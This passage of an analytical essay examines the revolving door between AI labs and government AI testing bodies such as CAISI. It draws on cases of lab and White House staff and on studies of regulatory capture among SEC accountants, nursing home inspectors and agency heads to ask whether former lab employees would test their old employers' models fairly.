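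The demand is not binding at present, and it concerns senior people. A researcher who leaves a lab for a junior job in an agency probably won't attract the Project's attention, but she might have more trouble 15 years later as a candidate for a senior job. The Project also makes no exception for people who worked on safety, and it dismisses Anthropic's claim to be more ethical than its competitors. The Trump administration quarreled with one company, while the Project objects to the whole industry, so a former lab employee could face suspicion from both parties for different reasons.

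Officials who served under Trump have made the same move. Ball, who defended Burns, was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. A year later he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to a profile in Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reported that Anthropic appointed a policy official from that term to its board after its leaders had clashed publicly with the White House over regulation. Labs evidently value government experience, so someone who starts in government still has a chance to work at a lab later.

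### Suspicion of people from think tanks

People who avoid working at labs can still be suspected of ties to them. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* connected two of Biden's advisers, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, to Anthropic, although neither had come to the White House from a lab. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Once in the White House, he recruited Buchanan from the think tank under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

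The link to Anthropic is Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan then helped to design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that advisers on loan might be serving their organisations' funders instead of the public.

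Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that he answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that the connections did not mean donors were dictating anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

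The story is weak evidence of improper influence. Anthropic's letter supporting the chip limits came years after Buchanan joined the White House, and agreeing with a company is not the same as working for it. Even so, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, funds a lot of AI policy work and is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that praised CAISI's staff. Someone who chooses a think tank over a lab to stay independent should find out who funds it.

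### Jacob Coxon's shares

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left two months before he would have received his first shares, giving up the money so he could speak freely. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

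His sacrifice counters the accusation that employees talk about dangerous AI because it makes their company's product sound powerful. It is also good evidence that he was sincere, since few people turn down a payment two months away to say something they don't believe, but it is no evidence that he was right about the danger. That depends on what he saw at the company and how well he understood it, and four months is a short time to see much.

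Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, so he could gain if his resignation hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. That seems unlikely to have been his motive, particularly as he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. If he applied to CAISI, though, an ethics official would have to ask about his OpenAI shares, regardless of what he had forfeited elsewhere.

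Coxon was addressing the public, which could judge him by what he gave up, while Burns needed the approval of a White House that apparently cared where he had worked. Giving up shares probably helps most with people who are worried about a financial stake.

### Why these cases are a poor guide

All these people were unusual before they entered government or left a lab. Christiano and Leung might have reached senior posts without working at OpenAI, and few newcomers could expect the same results from a similar job. There are also few of them, and most became known because someone wrote about a dispute or a senior appointment. Much of the evidence that lab experience can end a government career comes from a single White House decision.

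Reporters have little reason to follow junior staff, so it did not make the news if two years at OpenAI got one applicant an interview with a Senate committee or led an agency to quietly pass over another. The applicant who was passed over may never have learned the reason.

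## What studies of the revolving door found

Economists and political scientists have compared officials' decisions with their job histories to learn how people from industry usually behave in government. Most of these studies cover older industries, such as broadcasting, accounting and nursing homes.

According to the expertise hypothesis, people who have worked in an industry make better regulators because they know where to look for problems. If this is right, they should catch more errors than their colleagues and be at least as strict. According to the favouritism hypothesis, they go easy on the people they used to work with, out of loyalty, habit or the hope of going back. They should then be more lenient than their colleagues, and most lenient towards their former employer.

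Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. A tester who came from Google might find flaws in an OpenAI model that nobody else would notice, but overlook similar flaws in Google's. A study that measured only her average strictness could find no effect, which may be one reason the results are so mixed. Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, observed that a growing number of studies either found no conclusive evidence of capture or linked the revolving door to more aggressive regulation.

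### Communications commissioners

Two early studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, reached different conclusions about whether recruiting from the industry affected its decisions. Emery and Faccio summarise both in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. William Gormley found in 1979 that the commission was more likely to favour broadcasters when people moved into it from the broadcasting industry. In 1986, Jeffrey Cohen extended the analysis to commissioners' moves both into and out of the job, and found that an industry background did little to explain how they voted.

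Other scholars have cited both Cohen and Gormley as evidence that the revolving door influences regulators. The two readings are compatible if the influence came from the job a commissioner hoped to get next. Emery and Faccio also list Cohen among the researchers who found that lenient regulators were less likely to move to industry afterwards.

Neither study is much help to a newcomer. The commission had only seven seats at the time, so a few individuals could sway the results. Presidents also choose commissioners partly for their views. A president who wants light regulation may well appoint a broadcaster, whose votes then reflect the president's preferences as much as their time in the industry.

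### Accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The best evidence on entry comes from studies of much more junior officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, employs accountants to check companies' financial statements. Most of these accountants used to work for Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the "Big Four" firms that audit most public companies. An accountant who came from Deloitte may therefore review a company whose accounts Deloitte approved.

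In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) used freedom of information requests to get the job histories of more than 250 of these accountants, and studied over 19,000 reviews. To judge how well the accountants had done, they looked at statements that companies later had to correct, which had certainly contained an error. Teams that included someone who had worked at the company's audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch the error.

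The McCombs School of Business article *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* gives detection rates from the version of the study accepted by an accounting journal. Teams with no such connection caught errors in 32% of faulty statements, while teams with one caught them in 16% to 19%, depending on team size. This is a drop of 40% to 50%, larger than the 30% in the 2024 summary. The researchers may have revised their estimate, or the 30% may allow for other differences between the teams.

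The connected examiners asked fewer questions about the parts of the statements that turned out to be faulty, and when they did ask about a faulty part, the company was less likely to correct it. A CAISI tester could fail in similar ways, by not running a test that might embarrass her old lab or by running it and accepting the lab's explanation too readily.

The leniency didn't require a financial motive, since the examiners had no personal stake and no continuing relationship with the audit firm, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. Toynbee suspects the leniency is subconscious. It looks a lot like cultural capture. The examiners were also reviewing their old firm's clients, not the firm itself. Someone testing a model her former team built would have a closer tie and might find it even harder to be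 strict.

The effect is strongest in an examiner's first three to five years at the SEC and then begins to fade. The SEC seems to be careful about assignments only in the first year, when an examiner has a 3% chance of being assigned a company that her old firm audited. In the second year the chance is 25%, roughly what one would expect if the SEC ignored the connection, since four firms do most of the audits. Under the one-year federal recusal rule, the imaginary researcher who left Anthropic in January 2027 could be testing its models 11 months after joining CAISI. If she resembles the accountants, her bias would still be close to its strongest then.

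Kubic thinks a longer cooling-off period could improve the reviews, and notes that the American Accounting Association bars its members from reviewing work from their former institutions for five years after leaving. Toynbee replies that a fixed cutoff would not be easy for the SEC because it has too few staff. The same objection applies to CAISI. If most of the people who can test a frontier model come from three or four companies, five-year recusals would leave some models with hardly anyone to test them.

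Kubic and colleagues also found a weaker effect among examiners who had spent longer in other jobs between leaving the audit firm and joining the SEC. Someone who works at a think tank between a lab and CAISI might likewise arrive with less of the bias. But people who choose to work elsewhere first may have been less attached to their old firm to begin with.

The study supports being careful about which companies the SEC assigns to which examiner, rather than avoiding hires from industry. Of the accountants who conducted reviews, 76% had a connection to a Big Four firm, so the unconnected teams, which had the 32% success rate, must have included many people from one Big Four firm checking the clients of another. The study offers little evidence on whether a career civil servant would have done better. For CAISI, the lesson is to have former OpenAI staff test Google's models and former Google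 staff test OpenAI's.

### Nursing home inspectors

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing home inspectors, who are much closer in rank to a junior tester than a commissioner is. They found three separate kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulties homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough about enforcement. A past job in the industry did not predict the other two kinds, but wanting a future job there did.

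However, the inspectors' pro-industry attitudes and their past or hoped-for industry jobs explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector could feel sorry for a struggling nursing home and still report its violations. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that a few years at a lab will leave her with its opinions, because those opinions may not determine what she does.

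The SEC study measured something different, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this finding. Makkai and Braithwaite looked at toughness in general, while Kubic and colleagues looked at leniency towards companies connected to one former employer. An inspector who used to manage one of the 50 homes she inspects could favour it a great deal without much effect on her average. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that restricting appointments from industry is a flawed policy. Their evidence is a good argument against a blanket ban, but a weaker one against keeping people away from their former employer for a few years.

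### Heads of federal agencies

Federal agencies led by people with business experience tend to regulate more. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64% went there afterwards. Agencies whose leaders had private-sector experience took 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, and their total penalties were 486% higher. They also issued more new rules, weighted by importance, but not more rules that loosened regulation.

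This fits the expertise hypothesis better than favouritism, but Duchin and Wang also suggest a less flattering explanation. The same leaders were 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity. An official who makes rules complicated becomes more valuable to companies that need help with them. She can therefore profit from being strict, so strict regulation doesn't prove that she is serving the public.

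The numbers warrant caution because the draft gives the sample as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another. Penalties also increased much more than cases did, which suggests that a few enormous fines account for a good part of the increase in penalties. Most importantly, "private sector" means any company, so a former banker who runs an environmental agency counts as having come through the revolving door. The study can therefore show that business experience does not make agency heads passive, but not how they treat their old employers.

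Duchin and Wang found that moves between sectors were 86% more likely after the presidency changed parties, and that supporters of the incoming president's party were 270% more likely to move into government. For someone who hopes to return to government at a senior level, the election may matter more than whether she has spent three years at a lab or five.

### Officials who want a job in industry

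A former lab employee who expects to go back may have another reason to be lenient. In 2017, Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reviewed the evidence on people who leave oversight jobs for industry and found it mixed. Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade borrowers. Their analysts who later joined a company they had rated had, on average, rated it 0.18 to 0.23 grades too high. US patent examiners who left for industry had granted 10% to 16% more patents to the companies that later hired them.

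By contrast, SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their colleagues and had won tougher settlements, perhaps because being tough showed employers their skill. Ed deHaan, one of the researchers, acknowledged that these lawyers might have picked the easiest cases or declined to pursue certain companies. An outsider who sees only the cases the SEC brought cannot rule out either possibility.

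*Exit Strategy*, an article on congressional staff, found that members of Congress were more productive legislators when they employed aides who later became lobbyists, especially in the aides' last terms. These members' offices also gave lobbying firms more access. A member who hires an aide from AI policy circles may therefore get a hard worker, and may also have more meetings with the companies the aide hopes to join.

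These results suggest that the job an official hopes to get next can matter as much as the jobs she has held. A tester who plans to return to Anthropic in two years has a reason to please it, while one who hopes to join an independent evaluator has a reason to become known for finding things that others missed.

### Research on AI policy

The research on AI companies is thinner and answers a different question. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about how companies influence US policy. They held 17 interviews and counted how many of them identified each channel as important:

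| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda for policy discussions | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The revolving door came up in at most six interviews, fewer than any of these. The experts disagreed about its importance. Some thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to the industry or an interest in joining it later. Most of the examples were of people leaving government, such as congressional aides who became lobbyists.

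None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, and most did not think US AI policy was already captured. But Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also held the interviews when the US AI Safety Institute had barely opened and the experts had seen very few former lab staff in government.

A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation, which complicates the expertise hypothesis. An aide from a lab might talk a senator out of a bill because it would not work, or because the aide had absorbed the industry's dislike of it. Researchers could not distinguish these cases by counting strict and lenient bills. They would have to judge whether the bill was good, which would be hard because the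 experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Only 10 (4%) were revolving-door cases: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. Four of the 10 involved officials who still owned part of a company while in office.

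The share depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the 25 articles taken from experts' collection of articles about capture, but in only 5% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters stories. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100.

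Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition of the revolving door covers officials who take conflicting roles in companies and company staff who take conflicting roles in government, regardless of how they act in those roles. A former OpenAI researcher who joined a regulator and treated OpenAI harshly could still count. Wei and colleagues recorded what experts believed. Neither team compared decisions by former lab staff with decisions by other officials, so neither can say whether working at a lab changes how someone regulates.

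A better study would copy the design of the one on SEC accountants. It would need data on many model tests, the job histories of the people who ran them, and later evidence of which dangerous behaviours those people should have found. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders are unlikely to get this data soon.

### How far the results apply to junior lab staff

Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, argue that people should stop treating the revolving door as a single practice, because it varies by agency, seniority and industry. Their data cover 6,430 directors and executives of large US companies, few of whom have much in common with a young employee leaving a lab for CAISI. The accountants and nursing home inspectors are much better comparisons in rank than commissioners or agency heads. A junior tester does not set policy, but if she overlooks a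 danger, her superiors may never hear about it.

A lab researcher should still expect some bias toher old company after selling her shares, since the SEC examiners were lenient without any financial stake. She may also have made far more money from that company than an accountant makes at Deloitte, and may be more grateful to it as a result.

Her reasons for joining the lab probably matter more. Most people presumably join an audit firm for an ordinary accounting career, but some join a lab because they are worried about AI and want to learn enough to regulate it. Someone who leaves in protest may feel little loyalty to her former employer, so the SEC figures could overstate her leniency. She might instead be too harsh, which the SEC study would not detect because its main test counts missed errors and not false alarms.

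Testing a rival's models is not a perfect solution either. In one study that Chicago Booth described, stock analysts who were about to join a company gave it favourable forecasts and downgraded its competitors. A former OpenAI employee who still has friends there, or hopes to return, might be a little too ready to find fault with Claude.

AI testing also leaves more room for bias than accounting does. An SEC examiner can check a statement against written accounting standards, and a later correction may expose her mistake. Experts agree much less about how safe an AI model has to be, so a tester relies more on her own judgement and may never learn that she was wrong. Because testing depends more on judgement, experience building AI models may also be more useful at CAISI than auditing experience is at the SEC.
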